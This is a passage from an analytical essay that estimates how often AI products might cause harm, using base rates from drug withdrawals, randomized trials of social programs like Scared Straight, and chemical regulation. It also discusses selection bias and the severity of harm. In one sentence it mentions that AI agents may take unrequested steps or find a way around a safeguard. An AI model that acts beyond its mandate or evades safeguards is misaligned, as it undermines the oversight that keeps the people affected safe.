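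Ethical rules should produce roughly that result. Doctors aren't supposed to randomize patients if they already know which treatment is better, so the trials leave out new treatments that are obviously good or obviously bad. A treatment also counts as "better" even when the difference is very small. *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials* describes a review of American cancer trials in which only 24% had a statistically significant result in favor of the new treatment. The finding is still a useful corrective, because every one of these treatments had seemed promising enough for somebody to pay for a trial. It doesn't mean that half of new treatments do harm, since a treatment can be worse than the one it was compared with and still be much better than nothing.

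### What the medical rates would mean for AI

If AI went wrong exactly as often as medicine (k = 1 in the earlier notation), the medical figures would translate roughly as follows:

| Medical rate | An equal rate for AI |
|---|---|
| 1.35% to 4.2% of approved drugs withdrawn (Downing, Lexchin) | Of 100 thoroughly tested AI products, one to four would prove too harmful to keep |
| 32% of approved drugs with a later safety event (Downing) | About a third would turn out to have an important risk that was not clear at release |
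| 23.6% of hospital stays with an adverse event (Bates) | About one in four long and complicated jobs would injure somebody, usually not seriously |
| 24% of tested established practices no better (Herrera-Perez) | About a quarter of the established uses of AI that researchers tested would be no improvement on what came before |
| About half of new treatments better than old ones (Djulbegovic) | Where experts couldn't tell in advance, AI would do worse than the existing method about half the time |

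Only the hospital row counts injuries directly. The two drug rows count official responses to risk, and the last two count disappointing results, most of which wouldn't be accidents. Someone could quote the Downing study correctly to claim that medicine shows either a 1% or a 30% risk from AI.

There is still a good case for using medicine. It has complete cohorts, years of follow-up and an outside body that records problems, while well-meant interventions in general have none of these. Drug companies, like AI companies, want both to help people and to make money. Both release products into systems they don't fully understand, and people use those products in ways the makers never tested. For example, the FDA approved cisapride for nighttime acid reflux in adults, but many pediatricians gave it to babies with reflux. Lasser and colleagues cite reports that 24 of those babies died.

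The main objection is that a drug has to pass clinical trials before it goes on sale, which most AI products don't. Approved drugs should therefore have a better safety record than products without such a filter. But the trials can miss rare injuries. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). By the rule of three, a trial of 1,000 people with no cases of a particular injury can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 injuries per million users. Still, it would usually detect the harm from a drug that injured one patient in 50. An AI developer can run far more than 1,000 tests in an afternoon, but a simulated conversation is weaker evidence than a real patient, and often no outside body has to approve the results.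 On balance, this probably pushes k above 1 for AI products that nobody independent has tested.

Medicine also does most of its harm one patient at a time. A drug mainly affects the person who takes it, and a doctor who sees a bad reaction can stop the treatment. An AI system that screens job applications or controls machinery can hurt people who never chose to use it, so a rate per user would leave out some of the victims. Exceptions in medicine, such as thalidomide, are unusual enough that drug records contain little information about harm to bystanders.

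AI also changes much faster than drugs do. A drug remains the same molecule, so evidence about it accumulates over the years. In the Downing study, the median affected drug had its first safety event after 4.2 years, and an AI company may replace its model several times in that period. It might replace a harmful version before anyone noticed the harm, which would limit the damage but also leave it unrecorded.

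Fast replacement makes the choice of denominator matter even more. If a company releases a new version every six months for ten years, that could count as one product or as 20. At the Downing withdrawal rate, one product has a 1.35% chance of proving too harmful to keep. With 20 independent products, the chance that at least one will is about 24%, or about 58% at Lexchin's rate. Successive versions aren't independent, because they share much of their design and testing, so the right figure is probably between the rates for one product and for 20. Drug records don't help narrow that range, because a drug company that changes the molecule has to start its trials again.

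## Social programs as the reference class

A drug has to pass trials before doctors can prescribe it, but a government or charity can usually start a social program, such as counseling, job training or an after-school club, without testing it first. People often cite a few programs that did harm in arguments about good intentions, and the best documented of these dates back nearly 90 years.

### A program that its participants praised

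In the 1930s Richard Cabot, a physician at Harvard, wanted to know whether a friendly adult could keep boys from turning to crime. His Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study recruited 650 boys from working-class areas of two Massachusetts cities. Psychologists matched them in pairs on 142 characteristics and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) reports that the boys chosen for help had counselors for an average of five and a half years. The counselors visited about twice a month, tutored the boys, took them on trips and advised their families. The other boys received no special services. Wartime shortages cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942 and ended the program in 1945.

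Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men again in the 1970s and published the main results in 1978. About two-thirds of the treated men said the project had helped them, and most remembered their counselors fondly, according to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995). But Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study* reports that, according to their records, the treated men had done no better than the others on any outcome and significantly worse on several. They were more likely to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness and to die before 35. Those who had committed one crime were also more likely to commit another. McCord counted a serious conviction, an early death, or a diagnosis of alcoholism or severe mental illness as an undesirable outcome, and 42% of the treated men had at least one, compared with 32%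 of the others.

Like the doctors who prescribed encainide, the men who praised the program had no way of seeing its harm without a comparison group.

Later evidence has made some of the harm less certain. Welsh and colleagues traced deaths up to 2017, when 88% of the men had died. Eighteen treated men and 14 men in the control group had died before 40, a difference that could easily be chance, and there was no significant difference at any later cutoff up to 65. Over the whole period, the treated men's death rate was 18% higher, but the plausible range ran from 2% lower to 41% higher. The study covered only deaths, so it doesn't affect McCord's findings on alcoholism and crime. Someone classifying the program would have called it useless in 1956 and harmful in 1978, and would now have to decide how much weight to give each outcome.

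### Scared Straight

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began trying to frighten visiting teenagers out of crime with aggressive accounts of prison life, often including exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit. It had no comparison group, but more than 30 jurisdictions soon copied the program.

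Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, found nine trials of such prison visits, with 946 young people in all. Seven had suitable figures on reoffending, and the table shows six of those. The odds ratio is the odds of reoffending for teenagers in the program divided by the odds for the comparison group, so a ratio above 1 means that teenagers in the program were more likely to reoffend.

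| Trial | Reoffended, program | Reoffended, no program | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 43% | 17% | 3.75 |
| Illinois, 1979 | 17% | 12% | 1.51 |
| Virginia, 1981 | 41% | 39% | 1.09 |
| Texas, 1981 | 36% to 39% | 28% | 1.48 |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 41% | 11% | 5.45 |
| California, 1983 | 81% | 67% | 2.09 |

The seventh, a second Michigan trial, found almost no difference (an odds ratio of 1.05). Pooling all seven gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.4. If 30% of a group of teenagers would have reoffended without the program, a ratio of 1.7 means about 42% would reoffend after it. The New Jersey trial had problems with its random assignment, but the pooled odds ratio without it is still significant, at 1.47.

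Only the 1967 Michigan trial and the New Jersey trial had statistically significant results on their own. The stronger evidence is that all seven trials found more crime among participants. If the visits made no difference, that would happen by chance only once in 128 times. In Illinois, the police had further contact with a larger share of participants than of the comparison group, yet surveys of participants, parents and teachers found unanimous support for the program.

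The evidence that Scared Straight causes harm isn't conclusive. The trials were small, and the most recent dates from 1992. A later meta-analysis of 13 studies, which also included other outcomes related to delinquency, found no significant effect overall. The program may therefore be useless rather than harmful, but none of this evidence supports the success rate in the film.

### From two famous cases to a rate

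Cambridge-Somerville and Scared Straight are famous because they seemed to do harm, so they have the same problem as thalidomide. Welsh and Rocque, in *When crime prevention harms*, a 2014 paper, looked for the denominator. They took 15 systematic reviews of crime prevention by the Campbell Collaboration, which reviews research on social policy, and counted the results in every study the reviews covered. The 574 studies produced 645 separate results:

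| Effect on crime | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly less crime | 232 | 36.0% |
| No significant effect | 391 | 60.6% |
| Significantly more crime | 22 | 3.4% |

The 22 harmful results each came from a different study, so 3.8% of the 574 studies had one. The share of new drugs withdrawn from the market in Canada is similar, but it reflects regulators' decisions rather than measured effects.

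The rate of harmful results differed a lot between kinds of program. Two of the seven studies of Scared Straight had harmful results (29%), as did five of the 32 studies of boot camps (16%) and five of the 154 studies of drug courts (3%), which offer treatment under a judge's supervision. Seven of the 15 kinds of program had no harmful results. One of these was mentoring, the modern program that most resembles Cambridge-Somerville. Seven of its 20 studies found beneficial effects and 13 found null effects, but by the rule of three, finding no harm in 20 studies can't exclude a harm rate of about 15%. The Cambridge-Somerville study itself wasn't among the 574, because none of the 15 reviews included it.

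### How many of the 22 are luck?

Welsh and Rocque counted a result as harmful if the treated group did worse on crime by a statistically significant margin. At the usual 5% significance level, an ineffective program has a 2.5% chance of producing a harmful result. If none of the programs had done anything, about 16 of the 645 results would still have been harmful (645 × 0.025). Luck alone would produce at least the 22 they found about 9% of the time, so a skeptic could reasonably say that this record barely shows any harm. Welsh and Rocque acknowledge that they can't rule out sampling error. They also caution against calling a program harmful because of one bad result, since ten of the 22 studies found neutral or good effects on other outcomes.

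But the skeptic's assumption that no program had any effect is too strong. If it were true, there should also have been about 16 beneficial results, and there were 232. Programs that reduce crime will very rarely appear to increase it significantly, so fewer programs were likely to produce false findings of harm. If 250 of the results came from programs that really helped, the other 395 would have produced about ten harmful results by luck, leaving 12 unexplained.

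Requiring statistical significance also hides real harm, because a small trial often can't distinguish harm from chance. The Illinois trial of prison visits had 161 participants. If the visits truly raised police contact from 12% to 17%, a trial that size had only about a one in seven chance of a significant result. It would have needed about 1,550 participants to have an 80% chance.

Both errors fit into one equation. If H results came from harmful programs, Z came from ineffective ones, and trials detect a share w of real harms, then the expected number of harmful results is w·H + 0.025·Z. Setting this equal to 22 gives the true rate of harm under different assumptions:

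| Share of real harms detected | True rate if no program helped | True rate if 250 results came from programs that helped |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 10.7% |

The right-hand column is more realistic, given the 232 beneficial results. Between 2% and 11% of these programs seem to have increased crime, but we can't narrow that range from the count of 22 without knowing more about how much harm the trials could detect.

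The number of harms expected by chance depends on how harm is defined. If Welsh and Rocque had counted every result that leaned even slightly toward more crime, about 320 of the 645 results would have counted as harms even if no program had any effect. Finding only 22 would then have been strong evidence that the programs nearly always help. If they had instead required a second trial to confirm each significant harm, chance would have produced fewer than one confirmed harm, and nearly all of 22 confirmed harms could be treated as real.

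These calculations also account only for chance. Nineteen of the 22 studies with harmful results did not assign people at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. If judges sent tougher offenders to a boot camp, for example, the camp would look harmful even if it did nothing. It is just as possible for a court to make a harmful program look safe by picking promising offenders for it. Two of the three randomized studies were Scared Straight trials, and the third tested an anti-bullying program in Texas schools.

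### Quiet failures

The most common result in the crime studies was no significant effect, and the same is true of social programs in general. In *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, the sociologist Peter Rossi (1987) summed up two decades of evaluations in an "iron law" that the best guess about the measured effect of any large social program is zero. His "stainless steel law" is that better evaluations are more likely to find no effect. This is because people who join a program, or whom administrators choose for it, are often the ones who would have improved anyway, and random assignment removes that advantage.

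Rossi said the laws were slightly exaggerated and listed exceptions, such as old-age pensions and Medicare. He also mentioned a few evaluations that found effects in the wrong direction.

Newer figures are similar. *Is it fair to say that most social programmes don't work?*, a 2017 article from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, cites an Arnold Foundation survey of trials. The survey found weak or no positive effects for about 90% of the 90 educational programs that a US government institute had tested since 2002, and for about 75% of job-training and employment programs. Vital City's *When 'Can't Miss' Programs Fail* describes a review of ten large federal programs, nine of which had weak or no positive effects. Programs that have already passed some screening can do a bit better. *Letting Work What Works* (Meulen, Koning and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies of officially certified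 Dutch programs for young offenders and found a small average benefit, though several of the programs seemed ineffective.

Programs with "weak or no positive effects" can include some that do harm. *Proven programs are the exception, not the rule* (Anderson, 2008) cites a randomized study of government-funded after-school programs at 26 elementary schools. The study found that the programs did not improve academic results and increased suspensions and other disciplinary problems. Someone who looked only at test scores would have recorded a failure and missed the harm.

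80,000 Hours estimates that perhaps 1% to 10% of social programs have negative effects. It consulted three specialists: Anderson; Eva Vivalt, who founded a group that analyzes trials in poor countries; and Danielle Mason, then head of research at a British education charity. The article doesn't derive the range from a formula, and its only direct count of negative effects comes from the charity's guide to teaching methods, where two of 31 kinds of intervention (6%) did harm. Each kind combines many programs, so the 6% isn't a rate per program. The estimate is best read as an informed guess, though it roughly agrees with the range from the crime studies.

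Most social programs that caused no disaster had little or no benefit, so they don't support the objection, often made to lists of disasters, that many interventions succeeded for every one that went badly wrong. This doesn't change the rate of harm, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether a risk is worth taking. The crime studies found about ten significant benefits for each significant harm. In the education trials, only about nine of the 90 programs had more than a weak benefit. If 5% of the 90 did harm, which is around the middle of the 80,000 Hours range, there were only about two successes for each harmful program.

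A trial with a null result can also have missed a real benefit. In Vivalt's data, 60% to 70% of individual trial results were insignificant, but when she pooled the trials by type of intervention, 70% to 80% of the types had a significant benefit on at least one outcome. This is partly because pooled trials can detect smaller effects, as they did for the harm from Scared Straight. But testing many outcomes also makes it more likely that at least one will show a benefit by chance, so the 70% to 80% figure is probably too optimistic.

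### The programs nobody tests

All these rates come from a small and unusual share of programs. Vivalt roughly estimates that randomized trials test only 1% to 2% of programs. Suppose that 2% of programs are tested and 4% of those do harm. If 1% of untested programs do harm, the overall rate is also about 1%. If 10% do, the overall rate is 9.9%. We can therefore learn very little about the overall rate from the trials unless we have some reason to think that untested programs are similar.

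Untested social programs may be either worse or better than tested ones. 80,000 Hours thinks they are probably worse, because researchers prefer to study promising ideas. Rossi's "zinc law" implies the opposite, because it holds that only programs likely to fail get evaluated. Officials who are sure that a program works see no reason to test it, and Rossi noted that nobody had rigorously evaluated old-age pensions, which he considered America's most successful social program. The zinc law seems more convincing for programs with an obvious mechanism, such as sending people money, than for programs that try to change behavior, whose mechanisms are rarely as obvious.

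Publication is another source of selection. A search limited to journals and books would have missed 15 of the 22 crime studies that found harm, because those were dissertations or unpublished government reports. Such a search would underestimate how often programs do harm if journals accept successful results more readily, as McCord believed they do. The figure of 15 doesn't prove this preference, because many studies that found no harm also go unpublished.

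Television coverage has also favored the successes, at least for Scared Straight. Petrosino and colleagues report that a later series about these prison visits became the highest-rated program in its network's history. A viewer would have judged the risk less accurately than someone who had never heard of the visits.

### Where AI resembles a social program

AI is comparable to social programs mainly because both act on people who respond to them. A counselor's effect depends on what the client does next, while a pill's chemistry stays roughly the same whatever the patient thinks of it. *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010) discusses McCord's suggestion that the Cambridge-Somerville boys encouraged one another's delinquency at summer camps, perhaps by bragging about it. Nobody had planned for that, and inspecting the counselors' work would not have revealed it.

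The evidence that peers cause most such harm is weaker than the popularity of the idea suggests. Fourteen of the 19 harmful crime prevention programs that Welsh and Rocque could classify worked with people in groups. But many effective programs for young people also use groups, and critics point out that a few hours in a program add little to the influence that friends have the rest of the week.

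AI products can similarly go wrong because of how people respond to them. Even if the software works exactly as designed, a student might let an AI tutor do the thinking, or a lonely person might talk to a chatbot instead of making friends. Social programs therefore seem a better reference class than drugs for tutors, companions and counseling tools. Anderson describes a close precedent, a trial of 16 leading educational software products, many of them award winners. On average, the products made no difference to reading or math scores. They were far less capable than current AI, so the result is better evidence about how hard it is to improve learning than about what AI can do. Companies that judge such products by user ratings could also be misled, as the praise for Cambridge-Somerville and the Illinois visits shows.

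The class fits other AI products much less well. Rossi thought that programs meant to change individuals were especially likely to have no effect. A system that writes software or controls machinery can have an effect, good or bad, without changing anyone's character. Applying the low rate of harm from social programs to such a system would assume that it is as likely to do nothing as they are, which is implausible. In the earlier notation, k is probably well above 1 for these products.

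Harm from a popular AI product should be easier to detect than harm from Cambridge-Somerville, a program with 253 boys, because a company can randomly give a new feature to a million people and measure very small effects. Google and Microsoft had reportedly run 13,000 randomized trials of products and strategies by 2015, of which 80% to 90% found no significant effect. Companies can quickly measure outcomes they already record, such as how often people return. Effects on alcoholism and early death would take much longer to detect, and Cambridge-Somerville looked harmless in its first two follow-ups.

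A trial that long would be hard to run on AI. Rossi observed that researchers can't ordinarily evaluate a program that keeps changing, because they can't define what they are testing. AI companies update their models all the time. McCord could also compare the treated boys with 253 others who never had a counselor from the project. Once nearly everyone uses AI, researchers may struggle to find a comparable group of people who don't.

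## Chemicals as the reference class

Researchers who study industrial chemicals also struggle to find an unexposed comparison group, because some of these chemicals are in nearly everyone's blood. The harm rate for chemicals has a weaker denominator than the rate for drugs or social programs, because governments keep long lists of chemicals but nobody follows most of them to see whether they do harm.

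### How many chemicals there are

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed 86,862 chemicals in its inventory in summer 2025. It classed 42,578 of them as active, meaning they are known to be in use.

In the European Union, companies must register any substance they make or import in amounts of at least one tonne a year. They had registered about 21,500 by the last general deadline in 2018. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026), a consultancy's summary of official figures, reports about 361 new substances a year, so the total should now be around 24,000. A separate EU inventory of hazard classifications, which also covers substances sold in smaller amounts, has grown to 360,000.

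Wang and colleagues combined 22 national and regional inventories in 2020 and counted more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures worldwide. Companies kept the identities of over 50,000 of these confidential, and up to 70,000 had ambiguous descriptions.

Few chemicals face strict controls. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (Duvall, Carra and Morrow, 2026), a review of the main US chemicals law, mentions 21 chemicals: four whose restriction rules are in court or due for amendment, three that need final rules and 14 that need proposed ones. Adding older cases such as PCBs, which Congress banned in 1976, would hardly change the rate. The EU's list of "substances of very high concern", which may, for example, cause cancer or build up in the body, reached 253 entries in February 2026 (Manufacturing Chemist, *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to list of substances*, 2026).

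The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has also begun screening substances that reach high volumes. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) covers 119 substances that companies newly registered at more than 100 tonnes a year, or moved up to that level, in 2024. The agency found that 18 of them might need an official hazard classification or a restriction.

| Numerator | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
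| 21 chemicals with US restriction rules made, pending or required | 42,578 active US chemicals | 0.05% |
| 253 EU entries of very high concern | 360,000 substances in the EU classification inventory | 0.07% |
| 253 EU entries of very high concern | about 24,000 registered EU substances | 1% |
| 18 substances flagged in screening | 119 high-volume substances screened | 15% |

These rates differ 300-fold. The 15% uses a lower standard than the others because it counts substances that might need action, not just those that someone decided to act on. But it is also the only rate for which someone looked at every substance in the denominator.

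The 1% isn't strictly a share of the 24,000 substances. Some of the 253 entries cover whole groups of chemicals, so the number of affected substances is higher, according to Recyclingportal's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to the Candidate List*. Some of those substances may also be missing from the 24,000.

### Unrestricted is not the same as harmless

The number of restricted chemicals depends heavily on how fast regulators work, so the US figure does not show that 99.95% of chemicals are safe. In 2025, companies registered 362 new substances, and ECHA added or updated nine entries on its list, a number that its annual report attributes to "prioritisation choices and timing constraints".

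Regulators also lack the data to judge most chemicals. When the US inventory began in the late 1970s, about 62,000 chemicals were already in use, and the law let them stay on sale without new tests. In 1998 EPA looked at roughly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest volumes. Only 7% had a full set of publicly available basic toxicity data, and 43% had none. A voluntary industry program later filled many of these gaps, but the agency still rarely orders tests. The *TSCA Mid-Year Update* from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond reports that EPA has not issued an order under its main testing power since October 2024.

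European law requires more data, though companies don't always supply it. ChemRadar reports that ECHA has checked the files on 34.5% of substances above 100 tonnes a year, and that many of the files were seriously deficient. Over five years the agency issued 1,198 decisions requesting 6,693 further pieces of information. Britain, which has run its own register since leaving the EU, is further behind. *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, from the British regulator HSE, says that most files submitted by the end of 2025 contained little data, because transitional rules still let companies supply it later. Nobody seems to have a good current figure for the share of all chemicals with adequate safety data.

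A chemical that regulators consider dangerous may stay in use. *How long will substances of very high concern still be allowed* (2026), an article by the campaign group CHEM Trust, reports that 23 substances of very high concern are still legal in plastics that touch food. The EU's food safety agency thought only one of these authorizations, for melamine, needed a review. The agency may well be right if very little of the other 22 gets into food, but an analyst still has to decide whether to count those 22 as harmful.

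So the share of chemicals that are harmful is probably higher than 0.05% to 1%. We can't correct these rates by looking only at tested chemicals, because toxicologists usually test the ones they already suspect.

### What suspicion does to the rate

Fung, Barrett and Huff (1995), in *The carcinogenesis bioassay in perspective*, measured how much this selection matters, using 400 chemicals that two US government programs had tested for cancer in rodents. A test usually has four groups, male and female rats and male and female mice, and its top dose is about the most the animals can tolerate. A chemical counted as positive if it caused cancer in at least one organ in at least one group. International criteria treat a chemical that is positive in both species as a likely cancer hazard to people.

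The programs chose 267 of the chemicals as suspected carcinogens, and the other 133 only because companies produced a lot of them or many people were exposed to them.

| | Chosen on suspicion | Chosen for volume or exposure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals tested | 267 | 133 | 400 |
| Positive in at least one group | 70% | about 20% | 52% |
| Positive in both species | about 31% | 6.8% | 23% |

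(The paper gives 68% for the suspects, but its count of 187 out of 267 is 70%.)

The share of tested chemicals that caused cancer in animals, 52%, depends on how many of them the programs chose on suspicion. If the programs had chosen 90% of the chemicals that way, the share would have been about 65%, and if they had chosen 10% that way, it would have been about 25%, even though chemicals in general would have been no more or less dangerous. The 52% therefore can't be taken as the share of all chemicals that cause cancer in animals.

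The selection formula from the discussion of remembered disasters also applies here. The odds of a positive result were about 2.3 for the suspected chemicals and 0.25 for the others, so selection on suspicion multiplied the odds by roughly nine. This is much less than the ratios in the hundreds for news coverage, but it was enough to raise the share of positive results from 20% to 70%. The toxicologists' suspicions were often right, and testing suspected chemicals first is a sensible way to protect people, but it makes the results useless as a base rate for all chemicals.

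The 20% may be too low for widely used chemicals, because Fung and colleagues put a chemical in the smaller group only if production or exposure was the sole reason for testing it. A widely used chemical that was also under suspicion would have gone into the other group. The rate for all widely used chemicals should therefore be somewhat above 20%, but we can't tell how far above without knowing how many of them were under suspicion.

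Fung and colleagues predicted that less than 5% to 10% of the 75,000 chemicals then in commercial use would be reasonably likely to cause cancer in people. This is a big extrapolation, because the 6.8% comes from nine chemicals out of 133. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%, and chemicals made in large volumes may differ from the tens of thousands of obscure ones. But even 5% of the 42,578 chemicals now active in the United States would be more than 2,000, about a hundred times as many as the 21 with restriction rules.

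Later work has focused on high-volume chemicals because people are more likely to encounter them. *How many high production chemicals are rodent carcinogens?* (Johnson, 2003) used the American definition of more than a million pounds a year, which thousands of chemicals meet. ECHA's screening is better suited to estimating a base rate because the agency chose its 119 substances by volume and date rather than by suspected harm. Its 15% is close to the 20% from the rodent tests, but the two figures measure different things because ECHA looked for many kinds of hazard besides cancer. It also relied on files that companies had submitted, some of which probably had gaps.

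Larger collections of rodent tests give rates close to the 52%, for similar reasons. *Use of Cell Viability Assay Data Improves the Prediction Accuracy* draws on a database of 1,481 tested chemicals and analyzes 314 of them, of which 178 (57%) caused cancer.

### Hazard and harm

A positive rodent test shows a hazard, that a chemical can cause cancer at some dose in some animal, whereas an accident rate counts people who fell ill. Fung and colleagues report that the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only five of the 400 chemicals as carcinogenic to humans and ten as probably so. All 15 were among the suspects. The 400 chemicals therefore give a rate of 52%, 23%, 4% or 1%, depending on how much evidence of danger to people one requires.

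Critics of the tests say that most positive results are false alarms. *Longer Rodent Bioassay Fails to Address 2-Year Bioassay's Flaws* (Manuppello and Willett, 2008), a letter from the animal-rights group PETA, reports that 259 of more than 500 chemicals tested positive. The program that ran the tests later classed only 89 of them as known or probable human carcinogens. Manuppello and Willett argue that near-toxic doses injure tissue and make the surviving cells divide faster to repair it, which raises the risk of tumors in a way that small doses would not. Some chemicals also cause cancer through processes that occur in rats or mice but not in people. Saccharin, which the letter doesn't mention, caused bladder tumors in rats through such a process. Its cancer warning was one of the four false alarms that Hansen and Tickner confirmed in their study of 88 alleged false alarms.

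The letter also cites a comparison of 121 tests with other published studies of the same chemicals. The results agreed 57% of the time, which is little better than the 50% or so expected from unrelated results if half of all tests are positive.

PETA wants to end these tests. That doesn't make its count wrong, but the count can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate, because a chemical that no agency has classed as a human carcinogen may be harmless to people, or there may be too little evidence to classify it. Counting the other 170 chemicals as false positives is the same mistake as assuming that every unrestricted chemical is safe.

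The letter was a reply to *The Limits of Two-Year Bioassay Exposure Regimens for Identifying Chemical Carcinogens*, in which Huff, Jacobson and Davis (2008) proposed even more demanding tests. They wanted to start exposing animals before birth and continue for 30 months or until the animals died naturally, because the usual two years can miss cancers that appear late. Huff also worked on the 1995 analysis. Both sides could be right, since a test can give false alarms for some chemicals and miss the danger of others.

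Scientists disagree mainly about what happens at low doses. Suppose a chemical gives cancer to 10% of rats, and people receive a ten-thousandth of the rats' dose. If risk is proportional to dose and people are as sensitive as rats, one person in 100,000 will get cancer, or 1,000 people in a population of 100 million. If the chemical is harmless below some threshold and people's dose is under it, nobody will. The rat test would give the same results in both cases, and a rise of one in 100,000 is far too small for doctors to notice.

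### Leaded gasoline, CFCs and PFAS

Some chemicals have done more harm than any drug has. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923, although people had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1924 five workers died after exposure to the compound at a refinery in New Jersey, and health researchers warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A federal committee studied drivers and garage workers for a few months and found no good grounds for a ban. It said that wider use might change this conclusion and recommended more research, but for decades the industry paid for and ran most of that research.

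In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. The United States began to cut the lead in gasoline in the 1970s and banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. McFarland and colleagues calculated in 2022 that lead from gasoline had lowered the average American's IQ by about 2.6 points, a loss too small for a parent or teacher to notice in one child.

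Midgley also led the team that developed CFCs as refrigerants in 1928. Refrigerators at the time used gases such as ammonia and methyl chloride, which sometimes leaked and killed people. CFCs were neither flammable nor very toxic, so they made refrigerators much safer. For more than 40 years, nobody had a good reason to worry about them.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and destroy ozone, which blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third, and two years later governments agreed on a treaty to limit CFCs. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, but the Antarctic ozone layer will probably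 not recover until the 2060s.

No rodent test would have caught the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer. CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe in a kitchen but also let them last long enough to reach the ozone layer.

PFAS are a family of thousands of compounds that repel water and grease. Companies have used them since the 1940s and 1950s in non-stick pans, raincoats, food packaging and firefighting foam. Two of the main producers, 3M and DuPont, had evidence by the 1970s that some PFAS were toxic to animals and building up in workers' blood, but the public learned little about this until around 2000. Nearly all Americans now have PFAS in their blood. Researchers have linked some PFAS to kidney cancer, high cholesterol and weaker responses to vaccines, though the total number of people harmed is unknown.

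Governments are still deciding what to do about most PFAS. ECHA's committees spent much of 2025 on a proposal from five countries to restrict the whole family in the EU. According to ChemRadar, the proposal has required more work than any other restriction so far. New limits on PFAS in food packaging took effect in August 2026 (Houba, 2026, *EU packaging regulation enters into force*). In November ECHA supported a broad restriction, according to a German news agency report, *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor* (2026).

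If the proposed PFAS restriction becomes law, the number of restricted chemicals in the EU could rise by one if we count families, or by more than 10,000 if we count compounds. Most of those compounds have never had a thorough safety test. Regulators want to treat them as a group because they or their breakdown products last so long in the environment, and because companies have often replaced one PFAS with a similar one.

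Lead and PFAS also don't fit well in a class of honest mistakes. Their makers didn't intend the harm, but they kept selling the products for decades after the first serious warnings. CFCs are a better example of harm that nobody foresaw.

### Releasing first and testing later

AI resembles chemicals more than drugs in how it reaches people. In most countries, a company can release an AI product to hundreds of millions of people without an outside body approving it first. Some of the possible harms would also be hard to trace. For example, people who rely on AI at work might lose a little skill, and like the lost IQ points, that loss could be large in total but too small to notice in any one person. Chemicals have also often hurt people who never chose to use them, such as children who breathed exhaust fumes, and drug records mostly leave out this kind of harm.

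A major difference between chemicals and AI models is that chemicals can persist after they are withdrawn. Lead stays in soil, and some CFCs last for a century in the air, so the ease of withdrawing a faulty model matters even more here than in the comparison with drugs. This should push k below 1 for models that run on a company's own servers. The effect is much smaller for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

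AI companies can also find problems faster, at least those that show up quickly in records of how people use their products. No such records existed for lead, and Patterson had to take measurements to show how far it had spread.

Unlike chemicals, AI agents can act, which pushes k upward. An agent can take steps nobody asked for and may find a way around a safeguard, whereas lead spreads only where air, water and people carry it.

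Safety tests of AI resemble rodent tests in two ways. Testers often push a model into extreme situations to see whether it will ever do something dangerous, and they concentrate on the models and behaviors that worry them most. So if half of such tests turn up dangerous behavior, that doesn't mean half of AI products will hurt someone, just as Fung and colleagues' 52% figure doesn't mean half of chemicals give people cancer.

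The rates for chemicals that nobody selected because they suspected a hazard are more relevant. If AI products were like those chemicals, about 7% to 20% of the widely used ones would have a hazard that showed up in demanding tests or deserved a regulator's attention. We can't tell from the inventories how many of them would go on to injure people.

Chemicals are no better for estimating how often a product turns out like leaded gasoline. Three disasters among 350,000 chemicals is less than 0.001%, but most of those chemicals never reached enough people to do harm on that scale. If only 300 reached that many people (a guess), the rate is 1%, over a thousand times higher. For an AI system that a billion people use, the smaller group is clearly the better comparison, but nobody has compiled a list of the chemicals in it, and some of them may be doing harm that we haven't noticed yet.

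## How the severity of harm changes the estimate

Leaded gasoline hardly affects the share of chemicals that do harm, because it is one product among hundreds of thousands, but it has a large effect on the total harm from chemicals. Someone deciding how much to worry about AI accidents needs to know their severity as well as their rate:

expected harm = rate of harm × average severity

When harm is heavy-tailed, a few extreme cases make up much of the total, and a large error in the accident rate may hardly matter. This gives people who cite disasters a good answer to the complaint that disasters are over-represented.

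Suppose critics of a class of 1,000 products list 100 as harmful. They report that one injured 10,000 people and the other 99 injured ten each. A skeptic then shows that 80 of the smaller cases were false alarms.

| | Critics' list | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful products | 100 | 20 |
| Rate of harm | 10% | 2% |
| People injured | 10,990 | 10,190 |
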